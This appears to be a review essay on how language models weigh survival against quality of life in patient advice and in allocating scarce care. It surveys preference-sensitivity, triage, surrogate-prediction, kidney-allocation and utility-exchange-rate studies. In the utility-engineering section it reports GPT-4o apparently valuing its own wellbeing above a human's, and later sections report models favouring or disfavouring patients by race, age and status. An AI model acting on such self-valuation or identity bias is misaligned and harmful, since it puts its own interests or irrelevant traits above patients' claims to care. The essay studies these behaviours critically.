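Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the web found no study that asked a language model to value EQ-5D states or answer time trade-off or standard gamble questions. The searches did not cover end-of-life choice tasks, so a study of those may exist.

Some related work uses the same tools for other purposes. Heijdra Suasnabar, in *Utilizing LLMs to Enhance Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, used GPT-4o to analyse data from 1,977 members of a Dutch coeliac association, with the aim of extending health questionnaires such as the EQ-5D. That could help decide what a questionnaire should ask, but it doesn't give a weight for any answer. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict patients' choices between treatments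 that differed in survival, health limitations and cost, but not how GPT-4 itself would choose.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could give a model the ten-year time trade-offs that interviewers used for the new UK value set, asking it first to answer as a member of the public and then to advise a patient who hasn't stated any preferences. Comparing the first set of answers with the UK weights would show whether they match the public's valuations of health states, and comparing the two sets would show whether the model's advice is consistent with its answers as a member of the public.

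## Do recommendations change when a patient says what matters?

A model's default matters much less if the model drops it when a patient says what they want. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this by adding different patient wishes to the same two cases and recording how aggressively each of four models proposed to treat the patient. One pair of wishes set quality of life against length of life, so the evidence is fairly direct, but the study is very small.

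### Two cases and thirteen conditions

Basu started with 98,759 notes that community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators had written about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. A keyword search found 69 notes that seemed to involve a preference-sensitive decision, and software turned 22 of them into vignettes. The main experiment used two of these vignettes, one about a patient who was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

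Each vignette had 13 versions. In the control version, the patient stated no preferences. The other 12 each added a statement in which the patient took one of two opposing sides on one of six subjects: quality of life against longevity, risk, cost, natural remedies, the burden of treatment, and how much say the patient wanted. On the first subject, the patient said either that quality of life mattered more than length of life and that they preferred "fewer burdensome side effects", or that they wanted to live as long as possible even if the side effects were severe.

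GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each answered every version once at temperature zero, for a total of 104 trials. Each model gave a short recommendation and rated it from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu ran DeepSeek-R1 on a single desktop computer, so it was probably a reduced version of the model.

The *default orientation* is a model's average rating in the control version. The *sensitivity index* is the size of the change from that rating when the patient states a wish, divided by 4, the largest change the scale allows. *Directional concordance* is the share of wishes for which the rating moved the way Basu predicted, such as down for quality of life and up for longevity. It covers eight of the 12 wishes, because Basu predicted no direction for the four about the burden of treatment or the patient's say.

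| Model | Default orientation | Mean sensitivity | Directional concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.625 |

The average shifts ran from about 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13 to 27 per cent of the largest possible change. The paper also gives them as 3 to 7 per cent, which looks like a mistake, because dividing the index by 4 a second time produces those figures. The two wishes about quality of life and longevity had an average index of 0.28, second only to the wishes about risk at 0.31.

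### Where the two wishes moved the ratings

The index leaves out the direction of a shift, but we can work out the ratings themselves from the paper's appendix:

| Model | Quality of life matters more | No stated preference | Longevity matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

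All four models reached 4.0 when the patient wanted to live as long as possible, even though their ratings differed by up to 1.5 points when the patient stated no preference. When the patient put quality of life first, the ratings ranged from 1.0 to 2.5. GPT-5.2 lowered its rating by one point in that case, but the rating was still higher than Claude's and Gemini's for a patient who stated no preference. If the ratings are comparable across models, a patient who cares most about quality of life could get more aggressive advice from GPT-5.2 after saying so than from Claude without saying so.

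Gemini's rating didn't change for this patient, which lowered its scores for both sensitivity and concordance. But its default rating was 2.0, so it could fall by only one point, and Gemini's usual advice may already have suited someone who wanted fewer side effects. The index divides every shift by 4, so a model that starts near one end of the scale looks unresponsive to preferences that would move its rating closer to that end.

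Every model acknowledged the patient's wish in every answer that the software could read. This is weak evidence that the wishes had any effect, because the models were instructed to take stated preferences into account and to report whether they had acknowledged them. Gemini reported both times that the wish for a better quality of life had influenced its recommendation, but its rating stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1, whose ratings moved most, was the only model that reported that a wish had made no difference.

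### How large a shift would be right?

Basu calls full acknowledgement of a patient's values combined with modest shifts in ratings a form of misalignment. That may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because nobody worked out how far the ratings should have moved. Someone with chest discomfort may need tests to rule out a heart attack, and a patient who puts quality of life first would probably still want them, so the right shift could be close to zero. For the patient on chemotherapy, it could be large, depending on how much time the treatment was likely to add. The software built each vignette from the opening of a care note and didn't add the expected survival or quality of life for each option.

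The patients' stated wishes are also vague. A patient who would give up one month of life for better health and a patient who would give up five years could both say that quality of life matters more to them. A model that gave them the same advice would often be wrong for at least one of them.

The models also produced the ratings themselves, and no doctor checked them. GPT-5.2 might rate a treatment 4 when Claude would rate it 3, and a model could lower its rating without changing the treatment it recommends. Almost every figure in the table above is an average of two answers, but DeepSeek-R1's rating for longevity comes from a single answer because the software couldn't read the other. Basu describes the study as a pilot and plans a larger one with 20 to 30 vignettes, repeated runs and a panel of clinicians.

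A stricter test would state how much survival the patient would trade for quality of life. For example, the patient might say they would give up two of their ten remaining years to be free of pain, but not three. The researcher could then check whether the model stops recommending the trade somewhere between two and three years. If a model's recommendations shifted toward the patient's preference, but it still recommended giving up five years, it would pass Basu's test of concordance and fail this one.

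### Six changes to the prompt

Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 respond more to the patient, using only the case about chest discomfort. Without any of them, the model's sensitivity index was 0.167, and its recommendation moved in the expected direction for four of the eight wishes.

| Change | Sensitivity index | Wishes with the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| List the patient's values first | 0.146 | 4 of 8 |
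| Score each treatment on several criteria | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |
| Report its own default first | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |
| Describe its advice for a patient with opposite values | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| Read examples of how values should change advice | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| Send the answer to an "ethics auditor" | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |

None of the gains was statistically significant, but the test could not have produced a significant result. It compared 13 pairs of ratings and ignored pairs with equal ratings, and no change to the prompt altered more than five ratings. With five differences, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, and Basu required one below 0.0083.

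The auditor, a second prompt that checked whether the advice fitted the patient's values, couldn't have improved the recommendations, because its comments never went back into them. The first step of the auditor run repeated the original prompt exactly, yet two of the 13 ratings changed. Listing the patient's values and describing advice for opposite values each changed two ratings as well, so those effects could easily be noise.

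GPT-5.2 received examples showing explicitly that a patient who puts quality of life first should get less aggressive care, and one who puts longevity first should get more. The examples didn't make its ratings move in the expected direction more often. This may be partly because its default rating in this case was already 4, so the four wishes that should have raised it could raise it only to the maximum.

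### Stating the ratio in emergency triage

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) told models exactly how much one harm should count against another in emergency triage, where the choice is whether to send someone to an emergency department. A model can miss a real emergency, which risks death or serious harm, or send someone who didn't need to go, which wastes time and money. This resembles trading survival against quality of life, but the cases don't vary years of life or the quality of those years, so the ratios below aren't exchange rates between the two.

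The researchers first worked out each model's default. They asked for the probability that a patient needed emergency care in one prompt, and whether the patient should go in another. One patient was a 58-year-old former smoker who had passed red urine once that morning, without pain. Suppose a model gives him a 15 per cent chance of needing emergency care and recommends that he go. If a missed emergency is *R* times as bad as a needless visit, sending him is the better choice when that probability is above 1 ÷ (1 + *R*). The model's decision therefore implies that *R* is at least 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7.

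Yamin and colleagues estimated the ratio using 1,248 versions of cases from an earlier study. They fitted a logistic regression to find the probability at which each model switched from keeping patients at home to sending them for care. A switch at one in 11, for example, gives a ratio of 10. This is like the switch point in a time trade-off, but with a probability instead of a number of years.

They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning. By default, the models treated a missed emergency as worse than a needless visit, but the strength of this preference ranged from moderate to strong and changed with the level of reasoning. A user who turned reasoning up or down could therefore change how the model weighs these two errors without knowing it.

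The researchers then stated the ratio in the prompt, using seven values from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed it closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their recommendations when reasoning was off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed theirs in the right direction at every level of reasoning, but not by enough, especially at the extremes.

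This shows a shortfall more clearly than Basu's ratings do, because the stated ratio determines how much a model's recommendations should change. But following the instruction exactly may not always be desirable. With a ratio of 1:100, a model would have to keep a patient at home unless it was about 99 per cent sure of an emergency, and many doctors would refuse to work that way.

The method assumes that the probability a model reports is the one it uses when it decides. If it reports 15 per cent but decides as if the probability were 40, the calculated ratio will be too high. Generally, between 80 and 100 per cent of decisions fitted the reported probabilities and a single ratio, so the assumption seems reasonable for most cases. The prompt also told the models to minimise expected cost, and patients don't usually talk like that. Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model can apply a number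 it has been given, which is easier than working out the number from what a patient says about their life.

### Predicting one patient's choices

Many patients won't mention what matters to them unless someone asks. In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write four conversations between a doctor and a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer. In the paternalistic version, the doctor recommended a mastectomy without asking about her priorities. In another, the doctor asked what was most important to her, heard about her job and her children, and arrived at a plan that avoided chemotherapy. Because GPT-4 wrote the patient's lines as well as the doctor's, the exercise shows that it can write such a conversation but doesn't test whether it can find out what a real patient wants.

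A more systematic way is to infer a patient's values from a series of choices, as in a discrete choice experiment. Cheng and colleagues created 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each had chosen between two treatments 48 times. GPT-4 saw 28 of a patient's choices and predicted the other 20. It was right 70.5 per cent of the time when the 28 questions were the same for every patient, and 69.9 per cent when they were picked at random.

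With only five sample answers, GPT-4 was right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Ten answers raised this to 64 per cent, and more added little. It did better when the two treatments differed more obviously. If five full choices help so little, a single sentence such as "quality matters more" probably helps even less, at least with close decisions.

In their journal abstract, the researchers call GPT-4's 70 per cent accuracy comparable to that of surrogates, the people who decide for patients who can't. An earlier conference abstract by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, put caregivers at 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The first comparison implies that GPT-4 only matches human predictions, and the second implies that it is much better. The fairest test would be to have relatives predict the same 20 answers.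 It would also help to fit a logistic regression to the same 28 answers, since it might do just as well without a language model.

### When the patient can no longer choose

Predictions matter most when a patient has lost the ability to decide. *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (Nolan, Balch and colleagues, 2024) is a proof of concept that used scenarios about 50 imaginary patients in this position, with each patient's values described in five ways. Three experts rated the models' recommendations, on average, 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. Scores were highest when the description was short and in ordinary prose. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and an average score doesn't show how much the advice changed with the patient's values.

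Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious system in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They describe a 26-year-old woman with a severe brain injury who is kept alive by a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. The predictor, or P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about her, such as emails, medical records, and answers she gave to questionnaires or choice experiments before her injury. Her family could then use it to predict what she would have chosen.

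Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed using surveys to predict a patient's wishes from their characteristics. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists age, education and religion among them. Critics objected that this treats a patient as the average of people like them. If most women of a patient's age and background wouldn't want a feeding tube, that system would predict that she wouldn't either. A P4 could predict that she would want one if her own writing suggested it.

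In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer the published objections. One, from Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, is that a P4 might default to the most common view in the original model's training data. This is a serious problem for choices between survival and quality of life, because most people write little about feeding tubes in their emails. The family could then mistake the model's default for the patient's wish. Earp and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can give the personal material more influence, but concede that only experiments can show how well this works.

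Other critics doubt that the personal material is good evidence, since people often write on social media to make an impression. Earp and colleagues suggest using questionnaires and interviews as well or instead. But another critic asks why someone willing to fill in a long questionnaire about future treatment would need a P4, when they could write an advance directive. Defenders of the P4 reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write directives, and that those who do often fail to foresee the situation they end up in. This is a fair defence of using old emails but a weaker defence of using questionnaires.

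It is also unclear what a P4 should predict. Suppose a patient would have refused an injection only because of a fear of needles. Earp and colleagues think the predictor should follow the patient's deeper values rather than the fear, and recommend the injection. This may be kinder, but it makes the predictor harder to check. Researchers usually test a predictor by asking healthy people what they would choose and counting how often its predictions match their answers. Under this proposal, a mismatch might mean that the predictor was right about their values.

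Families may also trust a P4 too much. A language model can sound certain when it has little evidence, and a daughter who disagrees with it may feel she has to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues would make using a P4 optional and leave the decision to people. They also suggest that it give a confidence level with each prediction, which would help only if those levels were accurate.

Earp and colleagues haven't finished their own prototype. They report that a similar predictor, which Starke's group built with other machine learning methods, was right up to 70.6 per cent of the time. Its developers consider that at least as good as typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy. Earp and colleagues also cite a study that used long interviews to simulate 1,052 people's survey answers with 85 per cent accuracy, and suggest that the same accuracy in medicine would be much better than that of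 most surrogates. But the study measured accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If they repeated 80 per cent of them, for example, the simulation would have matched only 68 per cent. The survey also wasn't about choosing medical treatment.

### What could a value label report?

Zohny and colleagues cite a criticism that IBM's Watson for Oncology, an older system for recommending cancer treatments, ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life rather than by quality of life. Doctors could have learned this from one line on a label, like the "Values In the Model" labels that Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE) proposed for medical AI in 2026.

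*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of the proposal, says a label could show whether a system leans towards aggressive or conservative treatment, and whether it puts a patient's autonomy before preventing harm. Developers would disclose any viewpoint they built in, such as an insurer's interest in saving money. The rest of the label would come from testing the system on a large library of vignettes and comparing its choices with those of patients, doctors, insurers and others. In one example, a young woman with anorexia refuses food supplements. Clinicians split 47 to 53 per cent over whether to respect her autonomy or prevent imminent harm, and 14 language models also disagreed about whether to place a feeding tube against her will.

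Basu offers the default orientations as a prototype for such a label, with separate entries for each field of medicine because GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4.0 in cardiology and 3.0 in oncology. Each rating comes from one patient, so they can't show how GPT-5.2 advises heart or cancer patients in general. VALUEPRISM could supply an entry on autonomy, although its ranking of the four principles often changed when doctors revised the tags. The triage results are better suited to a label because they come from 1,248 case versions and show both a model's default ratio and how well it follows a different one. None of these studies could provide an exchange rate between survival and quality of life.

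A label that gave only a model's default would also leave out how the model responds to a patient's stated wishes, which patients need to know. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro had the same default in Basu's test, but only Claude's rating fell when the patient put quality of life first. A useful label would give both the default and how much it changes when a patient states a wish, measured on cases where doctors or patients have agreed how large the change should be.

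The label would have to describe the finished product as well as the model inside it. An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, identified only 48 per cent of clear emergencies. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, whose probabilities separated emergencies from other cases well. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the priority the service gave to avoiding needless visits. But the service also missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict at the same rate of false alarms. They couldn't find out why, because OpenAI hasn't published the service's instructions and the version in the earlier study is no longer available.

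## How do models choose when patients compete for scarce care?

When two patients need the same hospital bed, a doctor or language model has to apply some principle to decide who should get it, because asking the patients what they value can't settle the question. The main principles differ on how to count survival and whether to count quality of life at all.

### Principles for dividing scarce care

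*How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* summarises eight principles that Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel discussed in a 2009 *Lancet* article. *Saving the most lives* counts every life equally, however long it will last, so for a single bed it favours the patient with the best chance of surviving. *Saving the most life-years*, which they call prognosis, also counts how long each patient would live afterwards. *Youngest first* favours people who have lived the least, and *sickest first* favours those in greatest need now. A *lottery* gives everyone the same chance, and *first come, first served* follows a waiting list. The last two principles reward people for being useful to others (instrumental value) or for past service (reciprocity).

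Persad and colleagues rejected waiting lists because they favour well-off people and invite corruption. They rejected treating the sickest first because it ignores prognosis and neglects people who may be worse off later. Their proposal, the *complete lives system*, gives priority to younger people who haven't yet lived a complete life, and uses prognosis to save more lives. *Pediatric cardiac care for the economically disadvantaged in India* points out that, unlike a youngest-first rule, the system puts children ahead of newborns.

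QALY maximisation would give the bed to whoever gains the most QALYs from it. Persad and colleagues resist this, partly because of the disability objection described earlier. QALY maximisation also ignores how much life each patient has already had, so ten QALYs count the same for a 20-year-old as for an 80-year-old. The complete lives system would put the 20-year-old first.

Some critics object to counting years as well. According to *Combatting Covid-19*, everybody should count equally, whatever their age, disability or life expectancy. That leaves few ways other than a lottery to choose between two patients who need the same bed. Official guidance doesn't settle the question either. *Among equity and dignity* reviewed European ethical guidelines from the COVID-19 pandemic and found ten that balanced fairness against the greatest total benefit. Some measured benefit in lives, some in years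 of life, and others in years and their quality.

### One bed and two patients

Suppose one intensive-care bed is free and two patients will die without it. Patient 1 is 30, has a 50 per cent chance of surviving in the bed, and would then live 40 years at a quality weight of 0.5. Patient 2 is 65, has an 80 per cent chance, and would then live 15 years at a weight of 0.9.

| Principle | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Who gets the bed |
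|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the most lives | 50% chance | 80% chance | Patient 2 |
| Saving the most life-years | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | 0.8 × 15 = 12 | Patient 1 |
| Maximising QALYs | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 | Patient 2 |
| Youngest first | aged 30 | aged 65 | Patient 1 |
| Lottery | 50% chance | 50% chance | Either |
| First come, first served | – | – | Whoever arrived first |

The QALY result is close, and patient 1 would get the bed at any quality weight above 0.54.

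A model that picks patient 2 could be maximising either the chance of survival or QALYs. A researcher could tell which by improving patient 1's later health and changing nothing else. At a quality weight of 0.8, patient 1's expected gain would be 16 QALYs, so a model that maximises QALYs should switch to patient 1, and one that maximises the chance of survival should not. Similarly, a model that picks patient 1 could be counting life-years or favouring youth. If patient 1 would live only 20 more years after leaving hospital, the expected gain would fall to 10 life-years, compared with 12 for patient 2, and only a model that favours youth should still pick patient 1.

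An experiment can therefore show how a model weighs quality of life in these decisions only if it varies quality of life separately from survival. Most of the studies below don't, but they help show which of the other principles models follow.

### Who gets the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models which of two patients should get a kidney, and compared the models' choices with those of people in earlier studies. In one experiment, each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. The 289 human respondents generally put age first, but might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of skin cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama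 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

If a model always favors the younger patient, no improvement in the older patient's health can make up for the age difference, at least within the range that the researchers tested.

Another experiment used cases on which people disagree. The models put more weight than people did on the years of life the transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less on obesity and time spent waiting. The models' choices therefore fit a policy of saving the most life-years, with some regard for instrumental value, while people's choices fit first come, first served somewhat better. None of the features described how well the patient would live with the new kidney. Obesity and past cancer might affect quality of life, but they also affect survival, so choices based on them don't show which of the two mattered.

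The models' choices were also more uniform than people's. In a simpler set of 14 pairs, people chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, while the models did so between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers also offered a coin flip, people often used it but the models rarely did.

Training can change some of this behaviour. After further training on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, a small open model, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 77 per cent of the same people's other choices, up from 58 per cent. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data reached 78 per cent, so the language model's wider knowledge didn't help much. The trained models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice.

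*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, a later paper by three of the same researchers, found almost the opposite attitude to chance. It tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning. In each case, two patients needed a kidney and differed only in that one had a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use. The kidney could go to either patient, or chance could decide. About 68 per cent of people gave it to the patient without the harmful habit. Models did so 9 per cent of the time when they reasoned first and 25 per cent when they did not, and most models let chance decide in nearly every answer.

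The models rated the patient about as responsible for the habit as people did (4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale). But they rated it more unfair to let the habit decide who got the kidney, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9 for people. They also rated patients as less responsible if those patients had no access to information about the risks, which made little difference to people's ratings. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that most of the models that rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random had acknowledged the responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness.

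The researchers attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the cases, not to how they worded the random option. Their two patients were identical except for a habit, which the prompt said made no medical difference. Most of the models were also newer, which could be part of the reason. The two studies suggest that models favour a lottery when patients have the same expected benefit, and often follow a rigid rule when the expected benefit differs. Because the second study held the medical outlook equal, it doesn't measure how many years of life a model would give up for a better quality of life.

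### Ventilators, mass casualties and a trolley problem

Earlier work tested whether models could follow rules that doctors already use. TRIAGE, a benchmark from 2024, is based on existing schemes for sorting injured people when there are too many to treat at once. Its creators' paper, *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, says these schemes aim to save as many lives as possible with limited resources. A high score shows that a model can apply such a scheme, but not that it would choose to save the most lives rather than the most life-years or QALYs. The emergency triage study by Yamin and colleagues doesn't test that preference either, because its patients weren't competing for a place.

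In *Simulating Ethics* (2025), language models also debated four proposed rules for allocating ventilators, all of which rank patients by short-term prognosis. One rule lets doctors take a ventilator away from a patient who gets worse and give it to someone else, and another forbids this. A third breaks ties by lottery, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health workers. The fourth gives essential workers an extra point. A model could support any of these rules without revealing how it values quality of life, because none of them takes it into account. They also ignore how long patients would live after recovering.

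*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* tested people and models on a medical version of the trolley problem, a dilemma about whether it is right to harm one person to save several. They rated three options: using a patient's organs to save others, moving badly injured patients into intensive care, and doing nothing. Most people rated taking the organs as not at all moral, and the models followed the rule against it even more closely, so they weren't simply saving as many lives as they could. Both people and models rejected doing nothing. Because the dilemma is between saving more people and respecting a patient's right not to be used, the ratings don't show how models would compare a long life in poor health with a shorter one in good health.

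### Exchange rates between lives

The studies so far compare a few patient features at a time. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate exchange rates between whole groups of people. They showed a model two outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or a number in another, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They swapped the order of the options and generally asked each question ten times.

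The next step turns these choices into utilities. The researchers assumed that an outcome's utility varies from answer to answer around an average, μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then:

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the averages into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50 per cent. The researchers found the averages and variances that best fitted all the choices, then fitted a curve for each group:

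U = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries is how many lives in one have the same utility as a given number in the other.

By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing, measured in QALYs, above that of a middle-class American. The researchers repeated the questions in seven languages and varied the phrasing, punctuation and option labels. The utilities were highly correlated across these versions.

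The formula can produce an exchange rate of ten to one from a weak preference. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries, b is 0.46 higher for Japan, and every variance is 1. The model would then choose one Japanese life over one American life only about 63 per cent of the time. But utility rises so slowly with the number of lives that it would take ten American lives to match one Japanese life, because 0.2 × ln(10) is 0.46. If a were 1, the same 63 per cent preference would give an exchange rate of only about 1.6 to one. An extreme rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one group, or that the number of people saved has little effect on its choices.

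Another objection is that the model had to choose one of the two outcomes. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) retested GPT-4o and let it say it was indifferent. It then valued the lives equally, so the earlier finding did not replicate. A model that values two lives equally still has to answer "A" or "B" when those are the only choices, and a slight association with a country's name could decide which. Swapping the order of the options doesn't remove that association. The checks by Mazeika and colleagues don't answer this objection, because they changed the wording but kept the forced choice.

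The neutral option can also hide a preference, because someone can sincerely say that all lives are equal and still tend to favour one kind of patient when only one can have the bed. If hospital software requires a model to rank patients without ties, the forced choices may predict its rankings better than the neutral answers do. So the ten-to-one figure is better seen as evidence of how GPT-4o breaks ties than as a measure of how much it values a life.

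Newer models also give consistent answers to forced choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, countries, animals and policies, and the utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back. But these preferences did not act as incentives for the models' behaviour. A consistent ranking of lives in forced choices is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do with a real waiting list.

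Even if the exchange rates were accurate, they would not show how a model trades survival against quality of life. The country comparisons count lives without describing their length or quality. The wellbeing comparisons use QALYs, which already combine length and quality of life, so they show only whose QALYs a model favors.

### When only the patient's identity differs

A model that prefers a 60-year-old to a 90-year-old may be treating old people unfairly, or it may be saving life-years, since the younger patient would probably live longer. To tell which, a researcher has to give both patients the same prognosis and change only who they are. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* lists sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and location among the criteria that should make no difference.

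Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, ran a large test of this kind on a version of GPT-5 in October 2025. The model made 30,618 choices between two patients, and the prompt said that both had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The table shows how each description changed a patient's chance of selection from the 50 per cent that equal treatment would give:

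| Patient's description | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | +30.7 |
| Black | White | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | +12.8 |
| Non-binary | Man | +10.0 |
| Woman | Man | +6.8 |
| Aged 30 | Aged 60 | +0.4 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | −8.9 |
| Major hospital donor | Non-donor | −18.0 |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | −19.4 |
| High-status professional | Hourly service worker | −19.5 |

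A youngest-first rule would favour 30-year-olds over 60-year-olds, but the model didn't do so significantly. The age result could fit the "fair innings" view, a recognised ethical position that everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan and someone of 90 has already had one. Or the model may have ignored the facts stated in the prompt and assumed that a 90-year-old would benefit less, which is the problem described earlier of a model using its own prognosis.

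Expected benefit can't explain the effect of race. Gandhi and Balas note that some people would defend giving priority to disadvantaged groups to correct past injustice. But a hospital would have to adopt such a policy openly, whereas the model may have applied it without being asked. The model also gave wealthy and well-connected patients lower priority than others, although human institutions often favour them.

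These figures probably exaggerate what would happen in practice. The model had to choose one patient and couldn't suggest a lottery, so a slight preference could decide every tie. The models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* could leave the choice to chance and usually did, though the patients in that study differed in habits rather than identity. GPT-5 chose the patient listed first 77 per cent of the time, which would be a serious fault in any real system. The resources were also things like a specialist appointment, a social worker's time or a grant, not an intensive-care bed, so we don't know whether it would make the same choices when one of the patients would die.

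Other models show a similar but smaller leaning on race. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) changed only the patient's race in emergency cases and found that five models' triage ratings moved by at least one level in 6 to 11 per cent of readings. Some of those changes may be random, but all five models overrated the urgency of Black patients more often than that of White patients. The counts for Black and White patients ranged from 7 and 0 to 14 and 2, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which otherwise identical patients got different care depending on their nationality, religion or body type.

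Patients' identities may also affect a model's choice when their expected benefits differ. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) presented four models with two patients who would each gain about 20 QALYs if treatment worked. Person A had an 85 per cent chance of success, and person B had either 82.5 or 78.75 per cent, so A's expected benefit was higher by 0.5 QALYs (17 against 16.5) or by 1.25. They asked the models how strongly they would favour each patient, before and after adding one more sentence about the patients.

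Under neutral wording, sentences about income, minority background and caring for others shifted the answers most, even though the instructions were to focus on clinical considerations. Other people depend on a carer, which could justify extra priority, but that isn't a clinical reason. The experiment came closer than most to testing QALYs, but the gain was the same for both patients and only the chance of success varied, so maximising survival and maximising QALYs would have ranked the two patients in the same order.

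Neither Gandhi and Balas nor Gibson and colleagues varied disability, the feature that bears most directly on survival and quality of life. A test could describe two patients with the same chance of survival and the same ten years to live, one of whom can't walk. A model that maximised QALYs with the England weights would choose the patient who can walk, while a model that counted lives or life-years would have no reason to prefer either. The researcher could then add that both patients rate their own health equally highly and tell the model to use those ratings. If the model still favoured the patient who can walk, expected benefit would no longer explain its choice, and it would be treating the disability itself as a reason not to save the other patient.

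## Does the trade-off stay the same when the question changes?

A patient might ask a chatbot the same question about chemotherapy twice, reword it, or paste in a hospital letter instead of describing the illness. If the model trades survival against quality of life at a different rate each time, a rate measured with one set of vignettes is a poor guide to the advice patients will get.

### Four meanings of consistency

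A model can be consistent in four ways. *Repeatability* means it gives the same answer to the same question. *Invariance* means its answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options. *Responsiveness* means its answer changes when something relevant changes, such as the patient's wishes. *Coherence* means its answers to different questions fit together. A coherent model never picks a dominated option, its preferences aren't circular, and its exchange rate doesn't change erratically as the durations change.

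Decision entropy measures only repeatability, and a model can be perfectly repeatable without being coherent. Take three treatments:

| Treatment | Years of life | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Severe |
| B | 6 | Moderate |
| C | 4 | Mild |

Suppose a model always prefers the longer life unless the pain is two levels worse. Treatment A gives the longest life with severe pain, B a shorter life with moderate pain, and C the shortest life with mild pain. The model picks A over B and B over C, because the pain is only one level worse with the longer life. But it picks C over A, because severe pain is two levels worse than mild pain. If a researcher asks about each pair ten times and always gets the same answer for that pair, the entropy of the answers for each pair is zero. Yet no quality weights fit all three choices, since A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than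 A. The advice a patient gets would depend on which two treatments they asked about.

An exchange rate that changes with the duration is less clearly a fault, because discounting or reluctance to give up the last few months of life could explain it.

### Rewording a case and reversing it

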